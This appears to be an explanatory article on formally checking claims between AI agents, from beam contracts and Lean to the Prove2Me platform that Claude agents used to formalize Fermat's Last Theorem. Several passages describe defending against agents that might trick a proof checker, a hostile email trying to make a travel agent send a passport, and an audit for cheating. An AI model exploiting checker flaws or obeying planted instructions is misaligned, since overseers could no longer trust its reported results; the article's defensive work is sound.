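# Formal verification of claims passed between modules in multi-agent AI systems

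## How one module can check what another claims

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program, a design or a piece of mathematics has a stated property, with each step checkable by a computer. Engineers and mathematicians have applied it to compilers, processors, an operating system and some very long proofs. It is now also used in multi-agent AI systems, where several AI agents (language models that can run programs and use tools) divide a problem among themselves. One agent may prove a lemma that another needs for a larger theorem, or compute a load that another needs to size a part. If these results aren't checked, an early mistake carries into everything that depends on it.

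A *module* is a part of a system with a defined job, inputs and outputs. Here it is usually an AI agent and sometimes an ordinary program. A *claim* is anything one module asserts and another may rely on, such as a theorem, a number with a unit or a report that a task is done. The *interface* is the fixed form a claim must take before another module will accept it. The *checker* is the program or agent that decides whether to accept the claim, and it must not be the claim's author.

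### A beam and three modules

A steel beam has one end clamped in a wall and a load P hanging from the free end. The textbook formula gives the drop at the free end as PL³/(3EI), where L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. If L = 1 m, E = 200 GPa and I = 10⁻⁷ m⁴, then 3EI is 60,000 N·m², so every 60 N of load lowers the end by 1 mm, and 600 N lowers it by 10 mm.

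Suppose a load module calculates the load P on a beam, a beam module calculates the beam's deflection under that load, and a clearance module determines whether the beam will touch a pipe underneath. The beam module has a *contract*, which states what it may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Here the contract is "if P is at most 600 N, deflection is at most 10 mm".

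The simplest interface between the load module and the beam module is a field that takes any number. The load module sends 600. If it was working in pounds-force, the real load is about 2,669 N and the beam sags 44 mm, but nothing in the message is malformed. A *type* closes this gap. A type is a label that a program checks and that limits what a value can be, and a field whose type is "force, with a unit" will not take a bare 600. Once the load module has to write "600 pounds-force", a program can convert the figure and compare it with the limit. (A module that wrongly writes "600 N" still gets through, since the program reads only the label.)

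A correctly labelled force of 700 N has the right type but still breaks the contract's assumption, so the system has to compare the value with the limit as well as read the label.

| Message | Real load | Deflection | Number-only field | Unit type | Contract's load limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, meant as pounds-force | 2,669 N | 44 mm | accepts | rejects | not reached |
| 700 N | 700 N | 11.7 mm | not used | accepts | rejects |
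| 600 N, rigid clamp | 600 N | 10 mm | not used | accepts | accepts |
| 600 N, clamp turns 0.002 radian | 600 N | 12 mm | not used | accepts | accepts |

The last row is awkward because a real clamp turns slightly under load. If it turns by 0.002 radian, about a tenth of a degree, the far end of a one-metre beam drops another 2 mm. The beam is then too low even though the unit is right, the load is within the limit and the arithmetic is correct, because the formula is for a wall that does not give.

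### Four kinds of check

The easiest checker to set up is a second model that reads the claim and assesses it. It can address any question, including one that nobody wrote into the interface, such as whether the wall is rigid. But its approval doesn't rule out any error. Two models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and the checker may accept a mistake because the explanation is fluent. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account from the verification company Galois, describes an example within a single agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes made a conceptual mistake, wrote the misunderstanding into its code comments, and then relied on those comments in later rounds.

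A test on examples compares a module's output with known answers for chosen inputs. One wrong output refutes the claim, but correct outputs don't prove it for untested inputs. The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Suppose the beam module computes deflection as PL²/(3EI) instead of PL³/(3EI). Every test on a one-metre beam passes, whatever the load, because 1² and 1³ are equal. On a two-metre beam, the module reports half the true deflection.

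A type check would have found that mistake without running anything, because PL²/(3EI) is a pure number and a deflection has to be a length. The check looks at unit labels rather than particular values, so its result holds for all inputs. But it can't catch an error that leaves the labels unchanged. For example, PL³/(48EI) is the correct formula for a beam that rests on two supports with the load in the middle. It has the right units and gives about 0.6 mm for 600 N, so a module that picked it from the handbook by mistake would pass the type check but fail the first comparison with a measured beam.

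A *proof* derives a statement from stated premises by fixed rules of logic. The clamped-beam formula and the values of L, E and I imply that every load up to 600 N gives at most 10 mm, including loads that nobody tried. Deriving the formula itself from the equation for bending would also reveal an error such as a 48 in place of the 3. That derivation would still assume that the beam does not rotate at the wall, because a proof supports its conclusion only if the premises hold and gives no evidence that they do.

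Fidelity and the trusted base still matter after a proof has passed. *Fidelity* is whether a formal statement has the same meaning as its informal source. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what people think it means. In the beam example, it includes the checker, the unit conversion, the three constants and the assumption that the wall is rigid.

### Lean: statements as types

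Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematics for a computer to check, checks proofs by checking types. An ordinary programming language gives the value 3 the type "integer". In Lean, a mathematical statement can also be a type, and a proof of the statement is a *term*, or expression, of that type. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's tutorial, describes one way to picture this, in which a statement is a type with exactly one element if it is true and no elements if it is false. Proving a statement means producing a term of that type, and checking the proof means confirming that the term has that type.

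An implication fits the same scheme. The type `p → q` contains functions that take any proof of p and return a proof of q. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (hA : p → q) (hB : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun hp => hB (hA hp)
```

The first line is the *statement*, which is what the theorem claims. For any propositions p, q and r, given a proof `hA` that p implies q and a proof `hB` that q implies r, it follows that p implies r. The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof `hp` of p, applies `hA` to get a proof of q, and then applies `hB` to get a proof of r. If an author swapped `hA` and `hB` in the second line, the types would no longer match and Lean would reject the proof.

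Lean's *kernel* is a small core program that accepts or rejects each proof. Lean's developers describe it as minimal and say it does nothing except check proof terms. People rarely write long terms by hand. They use *tactics*, which are programs that search for a proof and construct the term. Tactics can be large, experimental and full of bugs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. It checks proofs written by an AI agent in the same way, so the agent can be unreliable too.

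Lean also makes it easy to pass results between modules. Its kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a module that uses a theorem needs only the statement and the fact that a proof exists. For the same reason, Lean can check many proofs in parallel. A group of agents can agree on statements first and then work on the proofs separately.

There are two well-known ways to leave a gap in a Lean proof. One is to write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean then lets later proofs use the statement. The other is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In the tutorial, one line declares an axiom that the false proposition holds, and the next line uses it to "prove" that 1 = 0.

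One module's finished proof can depend on an unfinished proof in another module's file. In its usual editor, Lean puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, but Lean's developers warn that the mark appears even when something the theorem depends on contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and the list includes `sorryAx` if there is a `sorry` anywhere among those dependencies. The three standard axioms of Lean's logic are harmless, but any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

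The same guidance distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the checker. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these, Lean's developers recommend a *comparator*, a program that confirms that a submitted proof proves the original statement and uses only permitted axioms. However, they have also had to repair a kernel flaw that the comparator did not catch.

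### Untrusted authors and small checkers

The idea that a small trusted program can check a large untrusted one is about fifty years old. Milner (1972), in *Logic for Computable Functions*, described a proof-checking program at Stanford, soon known as LCF. Its user stated a goal and split it into subgoals with a fixed set of commands. Gordon, a member of the later LCF team, writes in his history *From LCF to HOL* that Milner set out to correct two shortcomings after moving to Edinburgh in about 1973: proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not easily add their own commands.

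Milner dealt with the memory problem by keeping theorems and discarding the steps of their proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early lines to make room. Because the system keeps no proofs, it needs some way to stop a user, or a user's faulty program, from writing down a theorem that hasn't been proved.

*Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) explains how Milner prevented false theorems in LCF. A goal and a theorem in LCF contain the same data, a list of assumptions and a conclusion, but have different types. Anybody can create a goal, but a value of type "theorem" can come only from an axiom or from applying a rule of inference to existing theorems. The type-checker of ML, a programming language that Milner's group designed for the purpose, enforces this. Users could therefore write whatever proof-search programs they liked. A bad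 one might waste time or fail, but it could not produce a false theorem.

The same technique works between agents. A proposal and an accepted result can both say "deflection is at most 10 mm", as long as they have different types and only the checker can create the accepted one.

The small trusted part still has to be correct. HOL, a proof assistant descended from LCF, had rules for introducing new definitions that, in Gordon's account, seemed obviously correct. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found that a definition made under those rules could introduce a contradiction. The problem was easily fixed by adding conditions to the rules, and a logician then wrote informal proofs that the revised rules were safe.

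LCF protects theorems inside one running program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) deals with claims sent between machines, where the recipient has no reason to trust the sender. The recipient, called the *code consumer*, might be an operating system that has to run a program from a *code producer*. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which sets out what operations a program may perform and what must hold when the program starts and finishes. The producer writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then derives the logical formula that must be proved directly from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof establishes it. After one successful check, the consumer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

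The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the consumer does the routine work of checking it. The consumer trusts its own policy and a simple proof validator, and needs no digital signature. Tampering with the code or the proof nearly always makes the check fail, and if an altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe.

"Safe" here means only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula's main example is an assembly-language function that adds up the integers in a list, and the proof shows that it reads only valid memory addresses and returns an integer. The policy doesn't require the sum to be correct, so a function that always returned zero would also satisfy it.

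*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's design to AI agents. The agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. For each tool call, the Airlock uses the agreed contract, a model of what the tool can do, and what the agent can see to derive a statement that the agent must prove. It makes the call only if the agent's proof passes verification. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating. The statement it would have to prove is false, so it can't supply a valid proof and the Airlock blocks the booking. If an email asks the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, the Airlock blocks that for the same reason.

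The Airlock does not need to detect that the agency has a commission at stake or that the email is a trick, which makes the design more attractive than asking a second model whether an action looks suspicious. The travel session is a constructed example, not a trial with real agencies, but the guarantee behind it is a theorem, with a version in Lean, that holds for every agent, including a hostile one. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues also accept that enforcing an agreement cannot correct terms that are wrong.

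### How contracts combine

Necula's policy fixed what holds when a program starts and what must hold when it finishes. The beam contract has the same shape, and engineers use it for parts that different companies design separately. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, wrote for the aerospace and car industries, where mismatches between suppliers' parts had tended to appear late and cause expensive delays. Their definition is short. Call each possible history of the system a *run*. A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the promise G are both sets of runs. If M is the set of runs that a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

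M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every run that the component can produce and in which the assumption holds is also a run in which the promise holds.

The contract does not apply to runs in which assumption A fails. If somebody hangs 700 N on the beam and it sags 11.7 mm, the beam module has still kept its contract, and whoever supplied the 700 N is at fault. This makes responsibility clear, but it is also risky, because every component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold. For example, "If P is below 600 N and above 700 N, the beam does not bend at all" has a valid proof because no load meets both conditions.

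Two contracts can be joined if module A's guarantee implies module B's assumption, and module B's guarantee then holds under module A's assumption. Suppose the load module's contract is "if the hanging mass is at most 60 kg, P is at most 600 N", which is true because 60 kg weighs about 589 N. The beam module assumes that P is at most 600 N. Together, the two contracts give "if the hanging mass is at most 60 kg, deflection is at most 10 mm", which the clearance module can use without any information about forces. The two-line Lean theorem above is this rule, with the mass limit as p, the load limit as q and the deflection limit as r.

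The load module's guarantee must satisfy the assumption in the deflection contract. If the load module could guarantee only "at most 650 N", both contracts would still be true, but we could conclude nothing from them about the deflection.

Benveniste and colleagues give a general formula that also covers modules which supply part of what each other needs. Write each promise in the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the combined promise is G₁ ∩ G₂, and the combined assumption is

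(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ means "all runs not in". The outside world has to satisfy both assumptions, except where the modules' own promises already take care of them. For the beam, take any run with a mass of at most 60 kg. If both promises hold in it, the load is at most 600 N, so both assumptions hold and the run is in the left part. If either promise fails, the run is in the right part. So the mass limit alone is enough, as before.

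One contract can also replace another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. A beam with twice the value of I sags less than 7 mm under 800 N, so its module can offer the contract "if P is at most 800 N, deflection is at most 8 mm". It can then replace the old module without anyone rechecking the load or clearance modules.

Joining contracts in a chain, from mass to load to deflection, is straightforward, but joining them in a loop needs more care. For example, when rainwater collects in the sag of a flat roof, the load on the beam beneath it depends on the beam's deflection, which in turn depends on the load. One module guarantees that the load is at most 600 N if the deflection is at most 10 mm, and the other guarantees that the deflection is at most 10 mm if the load is at most 600 N. These guarantees don't establish that either limit holds, because both are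 also true of a beam that carries 1,200 N and sags 20 mm, where neither assumption is met.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show the limit of letting two processes' guarantees depend on each other. One process repeatedly copies the value of d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0. Suppose each process guarantees that its own value is always 0, assuming that the other's is. Together, they do keep both values at 0. Now suppose each guarantees that its value will eventually be 1, assuming that the other's will. Each process still meets its specification, because it copies whatever value the other has, but both values stay at 0 forever.

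The cases differ in whether a promise can fail at a definite moment. "Always 0" can, because whichever process broke it first would do so while the other was still keeping its promise, and the contract forbids that. "Eventually 1" fails only if the 1 never comes, so neither process is the first to break it. Computer scientists call promises like "always 0" *safety properties*, and circular reasoning is easiest to justify for them. Abadi and Lamport therefore strengthened the contract by requiring the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. For the roof, that would mean starting from a dry beam and showing that neither the load nor the sag can pass its limit until after the other has.

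If one agent proves lemma 1 from lemma 2 while another proves lemma 2 from lemma 1, both proofs may be valid, but neither lemma is established, because theorems have no first moment from which an induction could start. A system can prevent this by recording which claims depend on which others in a *dependency graph* and keeping that graph free of cycles.

### Whether the statement is the right one

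None of these methods accounts for the clamp turning unless somebody thinks of that possibility and adds it to the model. Suppose a measurement shows that the clamp resists turning with a stiffness of 300,000 N·m per radian. The deflection formula gains a second term, PL² divided by that stiffness, and the largest load that keeps the beam within 10 mm falls from 600 N to 500 N. The new contract is as provable as the old one, but it now depends on a measurement that could be wrong.

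Lean's developers begin their guidance with the same distinction, between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. The second question is harder to automate because it requires comparing the formal statement with a claim in ordinary language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, identify this as the bottleneck for checking agents' plans. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. This range is a poor guide to the error rate in mathematics or engineering, because it comes from one benchmark in one formal language and the reviewers rate the certainty of seven of their nine principal findings as very low. But models' output in such work usually obeys the formal language's grammar, so the result does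 show that well-formed translations can often have the wrong meaning.

The Galois account illustrates this problem in Lean. Its author had Claude Code formalize an old research paper of his on concurrent programs, and he trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them. But more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, and if a definition is wrong, a theorem that uses it can be correct without being about the intended object. He had some confidence in the definitions because they looked plausible and things could be proved about them, but to be certain he would have had to audit the entire formalization by hand. Mistakes in the definitions were rare, but they caused no error message, and finding and undoing them took so long that he thought he would probably have finished sooner without the agent.

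## Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem with agents that exchange theorem statements

Some theorems need very little auditing, however long their proofs are. One is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean version uses only natural numbers, powers and the conditions that n is at least 3 and that a, b and c are greater than 0. A reader who learns a few symbols can compare it with the original in a minute, without the many definitions that troubled the Galois author.

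Pierre de Fermat wrote his Last Theorem in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long and draws on a great deal of other research. Wiles had presented an earlier version in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. He needed about a year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project to formalize a proof, which means rewriting it so that Lean can check every step.

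In August 2026 a group of Claude agents became the first to finish a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. They produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments). According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line goal theorem and no other Lean or mathematics. They did comment on priorities, as when Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who began the work, told the agents that a construction called the Jacobian "sounds high priority".

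The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. These numbers define an *elliptic curve*, a curve whose equation sets y² equal to a cubic in x. Wiles's part of the argument shows that the curve is *modular*, which roughly means that the coefficients of a highly symmetric function, a modular form, match counts of the curve's points modulo different primes. A theorem of Barry Mazur gives the curve a technical property needed for the last step. In that step, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet turns the modular form into another of a kind that does not exist, so there can be no such solution. One group of agents could work on Mazur's theorem while others relied on its statement.

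The agents also relied on other people's results. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard points out that the agents' version of Mazur's step works only for primes of at least 17. An older Lean project covers the remaining odd primes, because it had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem for odd regular primes, a class of exponents that includes every odd prime below 37.

### Why the first attempts failed

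Claude's first attempts failed. The agents proved some results early on, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform the agents later used, the agents also duplicated work. They could evidently prove things, because excluding generated boilerplate, these attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, or roughly 700,000 of the about 10.5 million that Anthropic counts.

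*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why drafting a large Lean proof with `sorry` in every gap and letting agents fill the gaps in a common set of files does not work at scale. First, when one lemma changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Second, agents that edit the same files interfere with one another, so a person or a supervising agent has to review and merge each contribution while the rest wait.

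Prove2Me, the platform Chen and colleagues built, has agents share theorem statements instead of files. It keeps a dependency graph of the statements, so the Fermat agents could see what to attempt next without remembering the project's history. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean has less to compile. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which agents can search to avoid proving a result twice.

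It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the platform. Anthropic says the successful run also had a new harness (the software that starts the agents, gives them tools and connects them), and it describes no run in which only the platform differed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless presents the platform as the only change between the same agents' failure and success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in judging the platform's effect on their own smaller projects, which got stronger models and the new platform at the same time.

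### Statements, proofs and disproofs

Work on Prove2Me begins when an agent submits a theorem without a proof. The submission has a description in ordinary language, a list of the libraries and definitions it uses, and a formal statement that ends in `sorry`. Suppose an agent submits this one:

```
theorem square_bound (a b : ℤ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by sorry
```

The platform accepts the theorem if it compiles, and from then on nobody can edit it. The proof is a separate file, and a different agent may write it:

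```
theorem solution (a b : ℤ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The last line calls a tactic that derives the inequality from the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Prove2Me compiles this file with the same versions of Lean and its libraries as the original. It checks that the file contains no `sorry` and no new axiom, and that the type of `solution` exactly matches that of the stored statement. Comparing the types shows whether the agent proved the required theorem or an easier one. If the agent had written ℕ instead of ℤ, its proof would be correct for natural numbers, but the platform would reject it.

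An agent can also submit a *disproof*, which is a proof of the statement's negation. If the first agent had written < instead of ≤, a second agent could disprove the theorem with a = b = 1, where both sides equal 2. The first agent could not then correct the stored statement. It would have to submit a new theorem with the extra condition a ≠ b, and the disproved one would stay on the platform.

Agents divide up a hard theorem by writing a *proof-sketch*, a Lean proof that has no `sorry` of its own but may import theorems from the platform that nobody has proved yet. The proof-sketch establishes its target, called the parent, if the imported statements, called the children, are true. The platform marks the parent as proved once every child has a proof. A child can also have its own proof-sketch and children.

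| Submission | What the Lean file contains | What follows if the platform accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | a statement ending in `sorry` | a new open problem |
| Proof | `solution`, with the theorem's exact type | the theorem counts as proved |
| Disproof | `solution`, with the negation as its type | the theorem counts as false |
| Proof-sketch | a proof that imports open theorems | the theorem counts as proved once all its imports do |

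### An example: the Sensitivity Conjecture

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019, which settled the Sensitivity Conjecture in computer science. Two of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube are called neighbours if an edge joins them. You can choose half the corners so that no two are neighbours, such as two opposite corners of a square. Huang showed that if you choose more than half, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. For example, any five corners of an ordinary cube include one with at least two neighbours among the five, because √3 is about 1.7 and the number of neighbours must be whole.

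The proof represents the cube by a matrix Aₙ with one row and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if its two corners are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Huang built Aₙ from four blocks, with Aₙ₋₁ and −Aₙ₋₁ on the diagonal and identity matrices in the other two positions.

The parent theorem needs three main lemmas about *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors. The first is that half the eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n. The second is Cauchy's interlace theorem. If deleting some rows and the matching columns of an N × N symmetric matrix leaves an m × m matrix, then the i-th largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix lies between the i-th largest and the (i + N − m)-th largest eigenvalues of the original. The third is that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix like Aₙ, or of a part of it, is no greater than the largest number of neighbours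 that any corner has. The agent that proved this lemma looked at the largest coordinate of an eigenvector. Multiplying by the matrix turns that coordinate into a sum with one term for each neighbour, and no term is bigger than the coordinate itself, so the eigenvalue cannot exceed the number of neighbours.

The parent's proof-sketch imports these lemmas, along with a small one showing that the nonzero entries of Aₙ correspond to pairs of neighbours, and combines them. For the ordinary cube, N is 8. If we choose five corners and keep only their rows and columns, m is 5. By the interlace theorem with i = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the fourth largest of A₃, since 1 + 8 − 5 = 4. The first four eigenvalues of A₃ are all √3, so the smaller matrix's largest eigenvalue is at least √3, and some chosen corner has at least √3 chosen neighbours. With only four corners,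 the theorem would use the fifth eigenvalue, which is −√3, and the argument would give no useful bound.

An agent can prove the interlace theorem without knowing that it is needed for a result about cubes, and without downloading or compiling the parent. But the proof must match the stored statement exactly. For instance, the Lean version of Huang's theorem avoids square roots by stating that n is at most the square of the number of neighbours, so a proof of the √n version would need a further step before the platform would accept it.

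During this project, one agent submitted a proof-sketch that imported the lemma `gotsman_linial`. A second agent disproved the lemma, which lacked a condition for a boundary case, much as the strict inequality above lacked a ≠ b. The proof-sketch still correctly showed that its target follows from the lemma, but nobody could ever prove the lemma. The first agent then submitted `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which included the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. The false lemma wasted some of the agents' work, but it did not lead the platform to mark anything false as proved.

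### Why nobody may edit a statement

Suppose that people could edit stored statements. After Lean has accepted the proof-sketch for Huang's theorem, somebody deletes half of the interlace theorem, leaving only the claim that the i-th largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the i-th largest of the original. An agent proves this shortened lemma. Every child now has a proof, so the platform marks the parent as proved. But the proof-sketch used the deleted half, a lower bound on the smaller matrix's eigenvalues, which nobody has proved. Both of Lean's checks were correct, but they used different statements with the same name.

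The platform could catch this by recompiling everything that depends on a lemma after each edit, but then agents would again wait for one another, as they did with shared files. If statements never change, a proof-sketch needs checking only once, and any later proof of a child must prove the same statement the proof-sketch assumed.

Changing a definition would do the same damage as changing a statement, because a statement's meaning depends on the definitions it imports. Upgrading Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, could also do this damage. Prove2Me therefore ties each theorem to fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib, which makes the results reproducible but hard to move to newer versions. When Anthropic moved the finished Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33, the upgrade changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair.

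Even when statements are fixed, two agents can submit proof-sketches that import each other's lemmas. Under the platform's rule, both lemmas then stay open, because neither can close before the other. The plan for rechecking the Fermat proof still included a separate test for cycles in the dependency graph.

The Fermat run ended abruptly because of the same rule. By the evening of 17 August, proof-sketches connected the remaining open statements to the goal. At 10:00 pm the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement. Within seconds it marked the parents as proved in turn, through Ribet's theorem and Wiles's argument to Fermat's Last Theorem.

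When a member of the team asked that night whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent advised saying only that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had compiled each proof against the statements of its child theorems, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, so an error in the platform's records could have left a gap in the overall proof. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built them as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. A comparator and a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

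### What people have to read

Anyone with an agent can submit a theorem to Prove2Me, and some of the statements will be false or won't mean what their authors intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written formalizations that found only about 43% of the proved statements faithful to their sources. No one can read hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean to find the unfaithful ones, so the platform limits what a person has to read.

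It organizes work into *missions*. A mission has a goal theorem, the definitions that the goal depends on, and a list of *milestones*, which are important intermediate lemmas. Each milestone pairs a statement in ordinary mathematical language, usually copied from the source paper or textbook, with the Lean theorem that formalizes it. The mission for Huang's theorem had four milestones, including the interlace theorem and the eigenvalues of Aₙ. The person who proposes the mission, its *captain*, can let an agent draft the statements but has to confirm each one. The drafts remain editable until then. The platform then publishes the final versions, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

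Milestones also give each important lemma a single statement, so that agents work on the same version. Otherwise, two agents might state the interlace theorem in different but correct ways, and a proof-sketch that imports one version couldn't use a proof of the other.

Many captains do not read Lean, so the platform provides a *read-back*. A separate agent receives the Lean statement and the definitions it uses, but not the source, and translates them into ordinary mathematics. The captain then compares the translation with the source.

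One read-back comes from a mission on a problem of Paul Erdős about writing n! as a product of distinct whole numbers larger than n. The source gives an equivalent form in terms of the numbers left over. For n = 3 and an upper limit M = 6, the available numbers are 4, 5 and 6. The number 6 alone gives 3!, and the leftover numbers 4 and 5 have the product 20, which is M!/(n!)², or 720/36. The agent pointed out in its translation that the Lean statement is that a set with the first product exists exactly when a set with the second product exists, without requiring one set to be what the other leaves over. The Lean statement also covers n = 0.

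The captain then has to decide whether these differences matter. It doesn't matter here that the two sets are independent, because whenever one set exists, the numbers outside it form the other. A similar looseness in a different theorem could make the formal statement much weaker than the source.

Withholding the source is sensible because a model that had seen it might write down what the code ought to mean rather than what it does mean. The method still depends on a language model's translation and on a captain who reads both versions carefully, and the platform can record only that the captain clicked to confirm. These limitations mattered little in the Fermat run because the goal was so simple. A theorem about modular forms would be a harder test because the captain would have to audit the definition of a modular form and everything it depends on.

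### Whether unaudited lemmas can do harm

In a mission, people have to audit only the goal, its definitions and the milestones. Chen and colleagues rightly argue that this is sound because people rely on the kernel's acceptance of a proof of the audited goal, whichever lemmas the agents chose along the way. They also correctly warn of a different kind of harm, in which a formalization that departs from its source "contaminates everything above it" because every proof-sketch that imports it inherits the error.

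An intermediate lemma may be false, in which case no agent can prove it, and its parent stays open until an agent finds another route. It may be true but weaker than intended, and then a proof-sketch that needs the stronger version will not compile. Its conditions may also be impossible to meet. If an agent stated the interlace theorem only for a smaller matrix with more rows than the original, the proof would be trivial, but a proof-sketch could use the lemma only by proving something false, such as that five is greater than eight. An error can pass upward through several unaudited statements written in the same mistaken terms, but it can't reach an audited statement, whose proof must have exactly the audited type. By then, the agents may have spent days on a branch that can't be used to prove any audited statement.

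The Fermat agents therefore usually had other agents check that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. A second model did these checks, and some were wrong. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Before anyone had built on the lemma, another agent had found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had "argued instead of computed".

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, a reviewer found a second mistake of its own. It had approved a lemma by cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation between maps, where cancelling is not allowed. Cancelling fails in the same way on a clock face, where 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both come to 6, although 3 and 9 are different hours. If both reviews had missed the errors, the agents would have lost time on lemmas that nobody could prove, but Fermat's Last Theorem would have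 been no less secure, which makes a fallible reviewer much easier to accept.

Proving a true lemma can also waste time if the lemma is more general than the argument needs. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma a colleague had expected to take a few days would require Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The lemma covered a wide class of elliptic curves, but the argument needed only one curve, for which there was a shortcut.

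The finished proof contains many statements that are narrower than the theorems they resemble. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared a selection of them with the published papers, using one AI agent to report differences and another to challenge the report. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve by geometric properties, such as the existence of a certain map onto the curve. The agents' definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's point counts at suitable primes. Asher found no theorem in the code that derives the geometric properties from this condition. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be an error, and Fermat's Last Theorem is unaffected because modular curves do not appear in its statement.

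The narrower statements could mislead people who reuse them. Prove2Me keeps every proved theorem in a library that is searchable through descriptions written by agents. Someone who finds a result there labelled as Ribet's theorem may assume it is the general theorem. Anthropic's documentation warns that none of its versions "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". A later proof sketch that imports one gets only what the Lean statement provides, so the risk is to people who rely on the label when writing a paper or planning their next project.

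### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran a comparator on it, and the proof passed. He also looked for signs of cheating, since an agent might exploit a flaw in Lean. The Next Web reports that he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, and he read them and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He considers it extremely unlikely that the proof relies on a trick, because the code plainly develops the mathematics the argument needs.

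He wrote on Xena that we learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and most number theorists are completely sure. As far as he can tell, the agents followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing. He was impressed that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of research in 11 days. He also told Anthropic that the result shows machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", since this one has many layers, each of which uses the ones below.

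His own project continues. He had promised his funders that he would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, and the agents went well beyond that. But he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from the one the agents formalized. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document.

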